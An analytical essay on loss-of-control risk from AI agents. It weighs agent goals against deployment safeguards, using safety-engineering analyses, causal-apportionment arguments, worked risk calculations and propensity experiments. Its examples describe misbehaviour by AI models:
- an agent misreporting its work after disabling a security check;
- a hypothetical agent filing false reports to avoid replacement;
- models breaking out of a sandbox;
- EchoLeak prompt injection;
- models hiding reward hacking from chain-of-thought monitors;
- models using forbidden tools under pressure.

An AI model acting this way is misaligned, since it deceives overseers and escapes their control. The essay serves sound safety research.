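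Suppose the engineer asks the agent at 10:00 to speed up a set of software tests. The agent finds that a security check takes most of the time and disables it. It finishes at 10:20 with a summary that mentions only the faster tests. A colleague approves the change at 10:35, and it goes live.

The company also has a monitor that reviews each session after it ends. OpenAI described a monitor of this kind in March 2026. According to miclchen's *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, it covers about 99.9% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic and reviews sessions within 30 minutes after they end. If the monitor in the example takes the full 30 minutes, it raises an alarm at 10:50. The safety team spends 20 minutes deciding what to do and orders the agent to stop at 11:10, when the change has been live for 35 minutes.

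No part of this loop failed. The monitor met its deadline, the team followed its procedure, and the stop command would have worked if it had come in time. Carlucci and colleagues list a late stop command among the system's unsafe control actions and trace it to causes such as delayed feedback and slow decision procedures. A more careful model might have left the security check alone, but the loop would be just as slow with any model. The company could fix the delay by holding each change until the monitor has reported, or by monitoring the agent while it works, as OpenAI does for long tasks.

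### The same robot in a care home and a factory

In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025), the University of York safety engineers McDermid, Jia and Habli compare this tradition with the way AI companies assess their models. They call the assessment of a model's general capabilities "upstream safety" and the assessment of a system in the setting where people will use it "downstream safety". In one of their examples, a humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on the force it can use because it handles frail people who may move unpredictably. In a factory, the people most at risk from the same robot are probably maintenance workers, and the most important safeguard may be a way to disable it before they come near.

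Upstream assessments deal with more abstract dangers. Google DeepMind's safety framework, for example, included a threshold for models that could acquire resources to run more copies of themselves. McDermid and colleagues point out that such a model might produce pictures of cats or search for signs of cancer, and that nobody can assess its benefits or risks without knowing what it is used for.

The two traditions also have very different standards of reliability. Safety engineers may aim for no more than one dangerous failure in a million operations or hours of use. In tests of AI models, tens of percent of attempts to get around safety training succeeded. McDermid and colleagues say this looks very far from acceptable, but add that whether it is acceptable depends on how people use the model. They also warn against relying on one AI system to guard another, because two models trained on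 the same data may have the same blind spots.

Downstream safety is difficult because nobody can list in advance every situation a general-purpose agent will face. McDermid and colleagues describe a similar problem with an electric motor for cars. A manufacturer might fit one to each wheel or use them only at the back, and analysing the motor for every possible arrangement was harder than analysing it in an actual design. An agent with a web browser and a credit card can face far more situations than the few arrangements possible for a motor. McDermid and colleagues leave open how safety engineering can cope with AI that its established methods don't cover.

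They do suggest using upstream research to ask better questions about particular settings. Researchers know, for instance, that AI systems often do worse in conditions unlike those they trained on. An engineer can then ask whether differences between French and German road signs would lead a self-driving car to make a dangerous manoeuvre.

A deployer can also repeat the assessment as the agent works. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, said in Ramesh (2026), *When the sandbox won't hold*, that a long task can create new risks, and that each change should prompt a review of what the model can do, which tools it can use and whether it should continue. But for an agent that takes thousands of steps an hour, another AI system would have to do most of this work, which again raises the problem of shared blind spots. The alternative is to restrict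 the agent to situations that people can list, which would make a general-purpose agent much less useful.

### How safeguards wear out

Carlucci and colleagues also used a safety engineering method called System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) to examine the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with other public documents and laws, as if these were the plans for a single system. They found about 50 points at which the plans were incomplete or needed checking. The documents cover technical controls such as sandboxes and lists of permitted commands in detail, but give much less information about who keeps the rules behind those controls up to date. They authorise someone to widen a deployment temporarily before an audit, but don't name anyone with the authority to narrow one. The companies may have such people, but outsiders can't check. Mylius (2025),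 in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, had already noted that developers' frameworks mentioned expert workshops and internal discussions but no systematic method for identifying hazards.

The other method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), looks at how ordinary variations in people's work can add up to an accident. Carlucci and colleagues describe four ways in which well-designed safeguards could weaken:

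- **The safeguards loosen together.** Staff make exceptions to the agent's permissions, remove alerts that have never caught anything, and keep the same review process while the agent produces more and more code. Each decision is reasonable. But they all respond to the same pressures, so a problem that gets past one safeguard becomes more likely to get past the others.
- **The company changes models.** The new model behaves differently overnight, while the monitoring still reflects the habits of the old one.
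- **The agent's work becomes the standard.** As the agent writes more of the code, tests and documentation, reviewers increasingly judge its work against its own earlier output, including any consistent mistakes.
- **The agent's explanation sways the reviewer.** People who read the agent's account of a change before or alongside the code tend to confirm that account instead of judging the code independently.

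None of this requires an agent with a goal of its own. Fillingham goes further in *Why Failure-Based Thinking Is Not Enough for AI Safety*, arguing that the deployment environment becomes the primary source of systemic risk as AI systems become more agentic.

The FRAM analysis can't establish that. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, so they don't know whether these patterns occur inside real companies. They also declined to rank the hazards by likelihood or severity, because the necessary data aren't public. More importantly for this dispute, FRAM assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that an agent deliberately evading its monitors would violate this assumption. Their results suggest that control could erode without a scheming agent, but reveal little about how much danger a scheming agent would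 add.

### Acting on what a deployer can change

In Apollo Research's *Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) say that a framework based on capabilities and propensities would be "intuitive and ideal", but that nobody knows enough to build one that policymakers could use today. Their argument for focusing on deployment therefore doesn't require that deployment matter more than the model.

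Experts disagree about which capabilities an AI system would need to escape human control, including whether it would need to be able to copy itself. Thresholds are also hard to set. Anthropic had one for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, while Google DeepMind had one for models that had substantially accelerated AI progress. Neither company framed these thresholds in terms of loss of control. There is also no agreed way to assess several moderately dangerous abilities in combination.

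Stix and colleagues therefore focus on deployment context, affordances and permissions. The power company could have used their framework before it gave its agent access to the grid.

A power company considering an AI agent would begin with the deployment context, meaning where the agent would operate and what it would be used for. Stix and colleagues contrast a military system that transcribes archive documents with one that helps select targets. Likewise, an agent that summarises old maintenance logs poses little danger to the company's customers, but one that operates breakers could cause severe harm before anyone had time to react. The company would trace what depends on each substation, including hospitals, water pumps and other automated systems. It might then decide against using an agent at all. Stix and colleagues would reject some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons,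 whatever their benefits.

If the company went ahead, it would ask whether the agent needed each of its affordances. The agent has to read fault reports to schedule maintenance, but it may not need to file them. Without that ability, it couldn't have used false reports to delay its replacement. It does need access to the breakers to balance the load, so the company would list everything it could do with them, including opening those at six substations at once.

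The company would then give the agent only the permissions its task requires. It could let the agent shut off one substation without approval but require an engineer to approve a second. Waiting for approval could be harmful during a storm, so the company would have to weigh the delay against the danger of a larger blackout. It would also prepare its engineers in case a more advanced agent tried to manipulate them into granting wider access.

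This limit would have made the blackout much smaller in both versions of the story, and nobody would have needed to know why the agent was opening breakers. But in the version with the mislabelled simulator, the company's engineers thought the agent had access only to a simulation, so they might have seen no reason to impose a limit. To avoid this, the company has to test what the agent can actually reach and build the limit into the breakers' own controls.

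Stix and colleagues think such limits would still be needed even if researchers solved alignment, because software can malfunction without pursuing a wrong goal. For example, users discovered that asking GPT-2 or GPT-3 about one very rare string of characters could produce an explanation of the word "distribute". That error was harmless, but a similar one could be serious in an agent that controls a power grid.

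### Agents that widen their own access

The framework is less reliable if an agent can change its own affordances. Stix and colleagues recognise that future systems might talk people into giving them more access or find ways round their restrictions. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got round the controls meant to isolate them and gained internet access, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

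Someone who stresses deployment can reply that this was still a deployment failure. The models ran under reduced safeguards, and they exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure. On this view, an agent's affordances include everything it could reach with effort, whether or not anyone intended it to have that access, and OpenAI had underestimated them.

That reply makes affordances depend partly on the agent's skill, because they then include whatever it can break into. A weaker model in the same sandbox might have had no route to the internet. A deployer therefore can't list an agent's affordances without estimating its capabilities, and Stix and colleagues hoped to avoid the uncertainty of such estimates. The problem is small for an unskilled agent in a well-built sandbox, but it grows as agents get better at hacking.

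Stix and colleagues offer the framework mainly for the present and the near future. They expect society eventually to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could get, enough ability and access for one malfunction to cause a loss of control. People might grant the access, or the system might take it. Monitoring, restrictions and emergency plans would then have to hold for as long as the system was in use. Stix and colleagues think most paths from this state eventually lead to a loss of control. But they don't estimate how likely this is or how soon it might happen, so their prediction is of little help to policymakers deciding how much usefulness to give up now.

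### Whether deployers have reason to be careful

All these measures depend on deployers choosing to use them. Stix and colleagues expect commercial and strategic competition to push even initially cautious deployers towards giving agents more access in more sensitive settings.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this problem is familiar and has known solutions. American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboat operators, mines and airlines all went through periods in which companies competed by neglecting safety, which they could do because other people bore much of the cost of accidents. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, this competition ended once regulation made the companies bear that cost. Inspections, safety standards and legal liability can all do this.

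They also argue that careful companies have done better in the market for self-driving cars. Waymo, which deployed its cars cautiously, has the best safety results. Cruise was more aggressive and fell behind, partly because it lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. The comparison covers only a few companies. Because regulators could revoke their permission to operate, it is better evidence that incentives work under such a regulator than that the market provides them on its own.

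Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media turned out differently. Investigators can usually tell whether a car's software caused a crash, but researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do. Harm from agents could resemble either case. A blackout that follows a recorded command to open six substations would be easy to trace, but the gradual weakening of a company's code reviews would be much harder to see, and the company might have little reason to look for it.

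Incentives that take effect after an accident also offer limited protection against a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if a deployer were powerful enough to bring down civilisation, its later bankruptcy would be little consolation. They propose preventing any one company from becoming that powerful, for example by keeping control of AI decentralised. They concede that if uncontrollable superintelligence is possible, spreading powerful AI more widely would make it harder to contain.

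## How goals and safeguards combine

Calling something the key determinant of a catastrophe can mean that the harm would not have happened without it, that it explains most of the difference between agents that cause harm and agents that don't, or that changing it would prevent the most harm for the money and effort spent. Lawyers face a similar ambiguity. Strassfeld's *Causal Comparisons* examines what people mean when they call one cause of a harm more important than another, and whether such comparisons could help divide legal responsibility. An agent's goals may be the key determinant in one sense and its safeguards in another, so part of the dispute disappears once people say which sense they mean.

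### Which causes were necessary

The staged blackout required the agent's aim of staying in service, its access to the breakers, and the existence of the grid. Asking what was necessary can rule out a cause, as it rules out a harmful goal in the version with the mislabelled simulator, but it can't rank the causes that remain. It also gives odd results when an agent has two ways in. If the agent could have reached the breakers through either its own account or a contractor's remote login, closing only one route would not have prevented the blackout. Neither route was therefore necessary, although the company should have closed both.

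In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, the geneticist Lewontin (2006) separates two problems that people often confuse. The first is to find out which of two alternative causes was at work. An investigator can sensibly ask whether the agent staged the blackout or mistook the grid for a simulator, because only one of these happened. The second is to measure how much each cause contributed when they worked together. If two men lay bricks to build a wall, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, Lewontin says, it would be absurd to compare the volumes of mortar and bricks.

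Physicists can sometimes work out how much each cause contributed to an effect. *Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober, 2010) gives the example of a particle that accelerates under both gravity and electricity. It makes sense to ask which contributed more, because one law gives the gravitational force and another gives the electrical force. There is no comparable law for calculating how much of a blackout an AI agent's goal causes by itself, because the goal causes none if the agent can't access any breakers. According to *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (Northcott, 2006), biologists widely agree that it likewise makes no sense to give either genes or environment particular credit for a trait in a single case.

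*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives investigators a way to sort the causes of an incident without estimating how much each contributed. The paper applies it to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could email hidden instructions to a user, and Copilot would reveal the user's private data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it.

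| Category | What it covers | In EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the software around the model | The surrounding software neither filtered out the malicious email nor blocked the outgoing data |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools, and the information the agent receives | The attacker's email was in an inbox that Copilot could read |
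| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | Copilot took the hidden instructions for the user's, or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway |

The categories don't match the two sides of the dispute. A failed filter is a system factor and excessive access to tools is a contextual one, although filters and limits on access are both safeguards that a deployer might control. A reward function could be either a system or a contextual factor, since it is part of how a developer builds an agent but also expresses the task. Ezell and colleagues tell investigators to choose whichever category best helps them find a fix.

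Outsiders can learn little about these incidents from public information. In EchoLeak, nobody outside Microsoft could tell whether Copilot had misunderstood the instructions or knowingly complied with them, the distinction that people who stress goals most want to draw. An investigator would need Copilot's activity logs, its written reasoning and records of changes to its defences. Even then, that reasoning might not reflect how the model reached its decision. Companies also delete such records. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default.

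### What explains the differences between cases

When scientists can't tell how much each cause contributed to a single case, they often ask what explains the differences across a population. The table below gives the expected number of breaches (harms that get past every safeguard) in a million runs for two invented agents under two levels of safeguards.

| | Strong safeguards (fail 1% of the time) | Weak safeguards (fail 20% of the time) |
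|---|---|---|
| **Agent attempts harm in 1 of 100,000 runs** | 0.1 | 2 |
| **Agent attempts harm in 1 of 1,000 runs** | 10 | 200 |

In an industry where every company uses the agent that rarely attempts harm, all the differences in outcomes between companies come from their safeguards, while in an industry where every company has strong safeguards, they all come from the agents. Two researchers who each surveyed one of these industries could calculate correctly and still reach opposite conclusions about what determines the outcome.

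Analysis of variance, the method Lewontin criticises, splits the variation in outcomes into a part due to each factor and a part due to their interaction. Suppose half the companies use each agent, and half of each group have strong safeguards. The agents then account for 37% of the variance, the safeguards for 32%, and their interaction for the remaining 31%. The two factors interact because weakening the safeguards increases harm far more when the agent often attempts it.

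Now suppose that only one company in ten uses the more dangerous agent. The safeguards' share falls to 6% and the agents' share rises to 52%, although each agent and safeguard works as before. Anyone who relied on the 6% to decide what to do would badly underestimate the value of better safeguards. Strengthening every weak safeguard would prevent about 90% of the breaches, and replacing every dangerous agent would prevent about 91%.

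Lewontin objected to this use of the method in human genetics. A trait can be entirely heritable in one population, meaning that genes account for all the variation, and a simple change in the environment can still alter it completely. This is why inborn errors of metabolism can be treated. Northcott later extended this criticism, calling analysis of variance ill-suited to measuring the strength of causes.

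Lewontin recommends studying the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for each combination of genotype and environment. He cites data from other researchers, who raised fruit fly larvae with different chromosomes at three temperatures. A few types survived poorly at every temperature, but most did well at some and badly at others, so no single ranking held at all three. Nobody can make such a table for complex human traits, because nobody can raise the same person in several environments. It is much easier to make one for AI agents, because a developer can run the same model under as many conditions as it can afford. Experiments have already found that changing the context can alter how often a model misbehaves.

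Such experiments also matter because causes can interact during training. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues quote OpenAI's explanation that changes that "had looked beneficial individually" may together have caused the problem.

### Where effort helps most

The top left cell of the table comes from a simple multiplication. In a million runs, an agent that attempts harm in 1 of 100,000 makes ten attempts, and safeguards that fail 1% of the time stop nearly all of them:

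1,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 0.01 = 0.1

The combined rate is about one breach in every ten million runs. Halving either the rate of attempts or the safeguards' failure rate would halve the number of breaches, so the better choice depends on what each would cost. Requiring a second engineer's approval may be cheaper than retraining the model, but retraining would help every company that uses the model.

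This calculation gives each agent only one try. If each agent that attempts harm instead makes 100 independent tries, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and the expected number of breaches rises to 6.3. Halving the number of agents that attempt harm reduces this to 3.2. Halving the chance that each try succeeds reduces it only to 3.9, because an agent that fails early still has many tries left. With 1,000 tries each, halving the chance per try lowers the expected number only from 10 to 9.9.

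The advantage of better goals in this example depends on nobody noticing the failed attempts. If a monitor catches half of them, and the company stops the agent the first time it catches one, the expected number of breaches falls from 6.3 to about 0.2, a far bigger improvement than halving either rate. But the company must treat a failed attempt as an emergency, even though it did no damage.

Assuming that tries are independent can also overstate or understate an agent's chance of success. An agent that uses the same bad password 100 times is no more likely to get in than one that uses it once, while an agent that learns from each failure may need far fewer than 100 tries.

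Agents can also cause harm without any bad aim, so the model needs another term:

Expected breaches = runs × (attempt rate × chance that an attempt succeeds + mistake rate × chance that the safeguards miss a mistake)

Suppose an agent makes a dangerous but honest mistake in 1 of 10,000 runs, and the safeguards miss 1% of these mistakes. That adds one breach per million runs. If agents that attempt harm try only once, the total is 1.1 breaches per million runs. Eliminating harmful goals would reduce the total only to 1.0, while halving the safeguards' failure rates would reduce it to 0.55. If those agents try 100 times, the total is 7.3. Eliminating harmful goals would then reduce it to 1.0, and halving the failure rates would reduce it to 4.4.

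The total number of breaches is the sum of deliberate and accidental ones, so we can calculate each kind's share. Mistakes cause about 91% of the 1.1 breaches. But we can't calculate how much of the deliberate share is due to goals and how much to safeguards, because those two factors multiply.

Counting breaches also treats them all as equally bad. An agent that chooses its target may do much more damage than one that causes a breach by mistake. If the average deliberate breach did 20 times as much damage as the average accident, deliberate breaches would cause most of the damage even when agents try only once. For catastrophes, the severity of breaches could matter more than their number, and nobody has good data on severity.

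In nuclear engineering, Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) distinguished a safety feature's importance for reducing risk further from its importance for keeping risk at its present level. In the example with 1.1 breaches, perfect safeguards could prevent at most another 1.1, while removing the existing safeguards would raise the total to 110. A company might therefore be right to spend its next dollar on something else but badly wrong to cut its existing spending on safeguards. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long used several such measures, which provide different insights depending on how engineers define them, according to its *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*.

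### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose a harmful command has to get past two safeguards, each of which fails 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both fail in 0.01% of cases. If there is also a 0.5% chance of a single fault that disables both, such as a stolen administrator password, the chance that both fail rises to about 0.51%, roughly 50 times as high. Halving the rate of each safeguard's separate faults would hardly reduce this, because nearly all of the risk comes from the shared fault.

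This problem is familiar in nuclear safety. A problem that affects one component at a plant may also affect its backups. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, experience shows that this possibility often accounts for a substantial part of the risk.

Engineers can reduce shared faults by separating a safeguard from the system it protects. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes such a design at ATLAS, an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. ATLAS has a dedicated safety system that can put equipment into a safe state without relying on the equipment's normal control software. A limit built into the breakers' own controls would protect the power company in the same way.

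The collider's history is also a reason to distrust precise estimates. In 2008 an electrical fault released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel, at a rate well above the worst credible case in an earlier risk analysis. A company that estimates its safeguards' failure rate at 1% could make the same mistake, especially if it has tested them only against accidents.

McDermid and colleagues warned that using one AI system to monitor another may create shared faults. Some of the best evidence comes from programming. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using 48 programs written by AI agents and a million random inputs. Many failures again coincided, often where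 the specification was difficult or ambiguous.

Ron and colleagues also combined the programs into groups of three that decided by majority vote. On average, a single program failed 387 times and a group failed 131 times. If the failures had been independent, the average group would have failed less than once. Voting still removed about two-thirds of the failures, and 11,844 groups never failed.

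*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to write, defend and test software, cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it. A company that upgrades both its agent and the model monitoring it could therefore give them more blind spots in common, even though each model is better. These findings come from ordinary tasks, and a monitor that looks for deliberate harm may do better or worse.

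Methods for giving models good aims can fail together too. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten methods, each with a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if they are perfectly correlated. They then compare seven actual methods against seven conditions under which they might fail, and tentatively conclude that the methods share many of these conditions. Their analysis is theoretical, so it can't establish how often such failures would occur.

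One of the shared conditions is that developers are unwilling or unable to accept what Dung and Mai call a safety tax, the money or performance they give up to make a system safe. The same condition could easily affect safeguards, since a company that rushes a model's training because a competitor is ahead may also rush the monitoring.

Dung and Mai recommend prioritizing methods that fail under different conditions from the rest, even if those methods are less reliable. The earlier numbers support this recommendation. Suppose a company has one safeguard that fails 1% of the time. If it adds an equally reliable one, and there is a 0.5% chance of a fault that disables both, the chance that both fail is 0.51%. If it instead adds one that fails 10% of the time but shares no faults with the first, that chance is 0.1%.

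### Multiplying chances when layers depend on each other

The chances that each protection fails can still be multiplied when the protections aren't independent, as long as each estimate assumes that the earlier ones have failed. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use this method to estimate the chance that AI destroys humanity. They describe four "survival stories", which act as layers of protection. Scientific barriers might prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If neither happens, the AI systems might have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity. Failing that, people might detect and disable the dangerous systems.

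The philosophers compare this to tossing up to four biased coins, where humanity survives if any lands heads. Someone who gives each layer a 50% chance of working if the earlier ones have failed should put the chance of destruction at about 6%. At 90% per layer it is 0.01%, and at 10% it is about 66%. These illustrative figures show how disagreements about individual layers can multiply into an enormous disagreement about the overall risk.

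Another example is an "alignment fan", who gives the four layers 10%, 20%, 50% and 40% chances of success, so the risk that all four fail is 21.6%. Raising the chance of good goals from 50% to 75% would halve this risk, as would raising the chance of successful oversight from 40% to 70%. But the oversight estimate applies only to AI systems that are extremely powerful and have goals that would lead them to destroy humanity, so a monitor's success with today's mostly cooperative agents is weak evidence about such systems.

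Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are pessimistic about oversight partly because small risks accumulate. People have to write the monitoring code and press the shutdown button, and both the people and the equipment sometimes fail. At a 0.1% risk per year, the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 years is about 63%. Even if AI helps to improve safety, as Carlsmith hopes, they expect periods when dangerous abilities get ahead of it. Their argument is strongest over thousands of years and much weaker for a company deciding whether to use an agent next winter.

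### How goals and safeguards affect each other

The simplest version of the model treats the rate of attempts and the safeguards' failure rate as independent. In practice, changing one often changes the other.

A deployer can affect how often an agent attempts a breach, because the agent's propensity to do so may appear only when something in the context triggers it. Safeguards can also deter an agent, as Carlsmith's account of its incentives suggests. If an alarm halves the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the agent therefore makes half as many attempts, the number of breaches falls by three-quarters.

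A developer's training choices can affect safeguards as well as the agent's propensities. Training reinforced probing in the OpenAI agents that later broke into Hugging Face, and a model with more practice at probing is harder to contain. Training can also make monitoring less effective. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which developers penalised a model for writing about reward hacking in its chain of thought. Strong pressure of this kind can lead a model to hide its reward hacking, so its goals seem better to someone who reads only the chain of thought.

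*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "dangerous valley" problem, in which real improvements in a model's behaviour can increase the risk to society. A developer won't release a model that behaves very badly, and releasing one that behaves very well is mostly safe. A model in between may be safe enough for the developer to profit from releasing it but too dangerous for everyone else.

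For example, suppose a developer would gain $100 million by releasing an agent and lose $1 billion, which is all it has, if the agent caused a catastrophe. It would release the agent if the chance of catastrophe were below 10%. Society would gain $500 million from the release but lose $50 billion in a catastrophe, so the release would benefit society only if the chance were below 1%. If the chance is 20%, the developer doesn't release the agent. If better training lowers it to 5%, the developer does, and society's expected loss is $2.5 billion, against a gain of $500 million. Yet training that lowered the chance below 1% would benefit both the developer and society, so the valley is no reason to stop improving models. Guest and colleagues think alignment work would be very beneficial overall if governments and others dealt with problems like this one, for instance by requiring a licence for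 risky releases.

Deployers may also be tempted to relax safeguards when a model seems safer. Suppose a new model attempts harm half as often as the old one, and the power company responds by dropping the second engineer's approval. The safeguards now fail 3% of the time instead of 1%. With one try per attempt, deliberate breaches rise from 0.1 to 0.15 per million runs. Accidental breaches rise from 1 to 3 per million, because the new model makes as many mistakes as the old one did. The company may also use a model it trusts for many more tasks, which increases the number of runs.

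The company might also be wrong about the model. Guest and colleagues describe a robot hand that was supposed to learn to grasp objects. Instead, it learned to hover between the camera and the object, and the people judging the video thought it had succeeded. They also worry about methods that work on current models but not on later ones. They think it may have been good for the world that Microsoft didn't do more to restrain its Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, because the chatbot's obvious misbehaviour did little harm and made more people aware of the problem.

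Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar argument about safeguards. In one of their scenarios, a safeguard stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because there is no disaster, nobody bans the research, and a later system gets past the safeguard and destroys humanity. The scenario makes it harder to judge a safeguard by the immediate harm it prevents. But they don't conclude that people should let such accidents happen, since preventing one may have almost no effect on the chance of a ban.

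If companies give better-behaved models looser safeguards, incident records will also be misleading about the models. Lewontin describes the same problem in genetics. Genes affect skin colour, employers discriminate by skin colour, and analysis of variance then counts the resulting income differences as heritable. In the table of breaches above, one agent is 100 times as dangerous as the other under the same safeguards. If companies use weak safeguards with the agent they trust and strong ones with the agent they don't, the records will show 2 breaches per million runs for the trusted agent and 10 for the other. The dangerous agent will seem only five times as dangerous, and finding the real difference requires testing both under the same conditions.

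## What experiments show when the model or its surroundings are changed

Incident records are biased because companies choose which safeguards go with which model. Experimenters can avoid this bias by setting the conditions themselves. They can run one model in many settings or many models in one setting, and count how often misbehavior occurs in each case. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, published *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), which did both. The study gave 23 models from four developers jobs in 11 simulated workplaces, varied 12 features of each workplace, and collected 628,653 runs.

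### Twelve changes to a workplace

In each workplace, the model can do something that people there would object to. In one, it sorts messages for a chief executive and can hold back a message that recommends getting rid of the model. In another, it filters spam and can throw out a security alert about AI. In a third, it reviews the work of copies of itself and can recommend deploying them even though they engaged in reward hacking. Järviniemi and colleagues call such actions "unsanctioned". They avoid "misaligned" because it suggests that the model's values differ from people's, which is only one possible explanation. Many of the actions are also fairly mild.

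The researchers divided the 12 factors into two groups. Strategic factors change how useful the unsanctioned action would be to an agent with a goal, so the instrumental convergence thesis predicts that they will matter. Non-strategic factors leave that usefulness unchanged.

| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| Whether the model has a stated goal | Whether its instructions warn against actions that people would disapprove of |
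| Whether people in the workplace have conflicting aims | Whether its instructions encourage it to act independently or to consult people |
| Whether it faces replacement or restriction | How its instructions tell it to reason |
| Whether a person will review its actions | How much irrelevant material surrounds the task |
| Whether the unsanctioned action would work | The date on which the scenario takes place |
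| Whether its chain of thought is private | The label it has to put around its reasoning |

In every run, the researchers set the factors at random and independently of one another. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each one changed the chance P of an unsanctioned action:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)))

The number b sets the starting rate for a particular model in a particular workplace, and each c is the contribution of one factor at its current setting. Adding to this sum multiplies the odds (the chance that the model misbehaves divided by the chance that it doesn't). A model that misbehaves in 10% of runs has odds of 1 to 9. If a conflict of goals multiplies the odds by 1.5, to 1.5 to 9, the model misbehaves in about 14% of runs. If it had started at 50%, the same conflict would raise the rate to 60%. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds to percentage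 points because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger change in behaviour than a rise from 50% to 54%.

The equation assumes that each factor multiplies the odds by the same amount regardless of the other factors, which may be wrong. On Carlsmith's account, for instance, a threat of replacement should matter more to an agent that expects nobody to review its actions.

The most influential strategic factors were giving the model a goal and putting that goal in conflict with people's aims. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a shorter account of the study, reports an effect of roughly 1.5 to 1 for each. In 92% of the cases where these factors had a clear effect on a particular model in a particular workplace, they made misbehaviour more common. Threats had less consistent effects. Among the non-strategic factors, models responded most to warnings against actions that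 people would disapprove of and to instructions about acting independently.

The researchers compared the two groups of factors by measuring how much better the equation fitted the data with only the strategic factors, only the non-strategic ones, or all 12. For example, the fit might improve by 60 points with the strategic factors alone, 50 with the non-strategic ones alone, and 100 with all 12. The strategic factors would then add 60 points if added first and 50 if added after the non-strategic ones. The average is 55, so their share of the improvement would be 55%. In the real data, the strategic factors' share was slightly over half, and for most of the 17 models with conclusive results it was between 30% and 70%.

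### What the even split says about goals

All 12 factors are part of the model's surroundings, even the stated goal, which the deployer would write in a real company. The split therefore doesn't show that goals cause half of all misbehaviour and safeguards the other half. The strategic share measures how much a model responds to incentives, and only as a fraction of what the 12 factors together explain. UK AISI also calls the split somewhat arbitrary, because other factors might have produced a different one. Shares in an analysis of variance similarly depend on the population.

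AISI thinks models act somewhat as if they were pursuing goals that conflict with their users' goals. One result counts against a strong version of this view. A model that withholds a message in order to stay in service should be sensitive to whether withholding it would work, but changing whether it would work had only a small effect. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that models respond less to consequences than to whatever stands out in the story. They add that the models may have missed the information about whether the action would work, because the scenarios often discussed conflicts and threats for several paragraphs but were more subtle about this.

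Strategic factors neither gained nor lost weight between the least capable group of models, which included GPT-4o, and the most capable, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. We might expect them to gain weight if more capable models pursue goals more effectively. Sensitivity to goal conflict seemed to grow with capability, though models differed widely. The effect was greatest in the Claude 4.5 models, especially in a workplace scenario where a user asks for an email opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips. When there was a conflict, these models often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the email. That might be ordinary caution, so the trend is weak evidence that models are acquiring goals of their own. All 23 models are also far less capable than the agents that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

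The study also counts only attempts, so it can't show how many of them a given safeguard would stop. OpenAI addressed that question after the Hugging Face intrusion by running a test with its production safeguards restored.

### Different models under the same pressure

Deployers put agents under pressure to finish tasks, often without meaning to. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this pressure on 12 models. Each agent has a task and two tools meant to complete it, one safe and one forbidden. Its instructions name the forbidden tool and explain the harm it would do. The safe tool always returns an error, and the agent learns that the software behind the tool is at fault.

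The agent then receives up to 12 messages, each applying more pressure than the last. A deadline might shrink from more than six months to less than an hour, and the senders might change from automated systems to board members. Other messages threaten the agent with replacement, offer it more power or suggest that nobody is checking its work. The researchers combined six kinds of pressure with 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation, which includes agents copying themselves and acquiring resources. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which an agent used the forbidden tool.

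| Model | No pressure | Pressure | Pressure, with a harmless-sounding tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2 | 10.5 | 40.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 12.2 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 46.1 | 61.4 |
| o3-mini | 15.6 | 33.2 | 50.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 79.0 | 84.3 |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6 | 46.9 | 64.2 |

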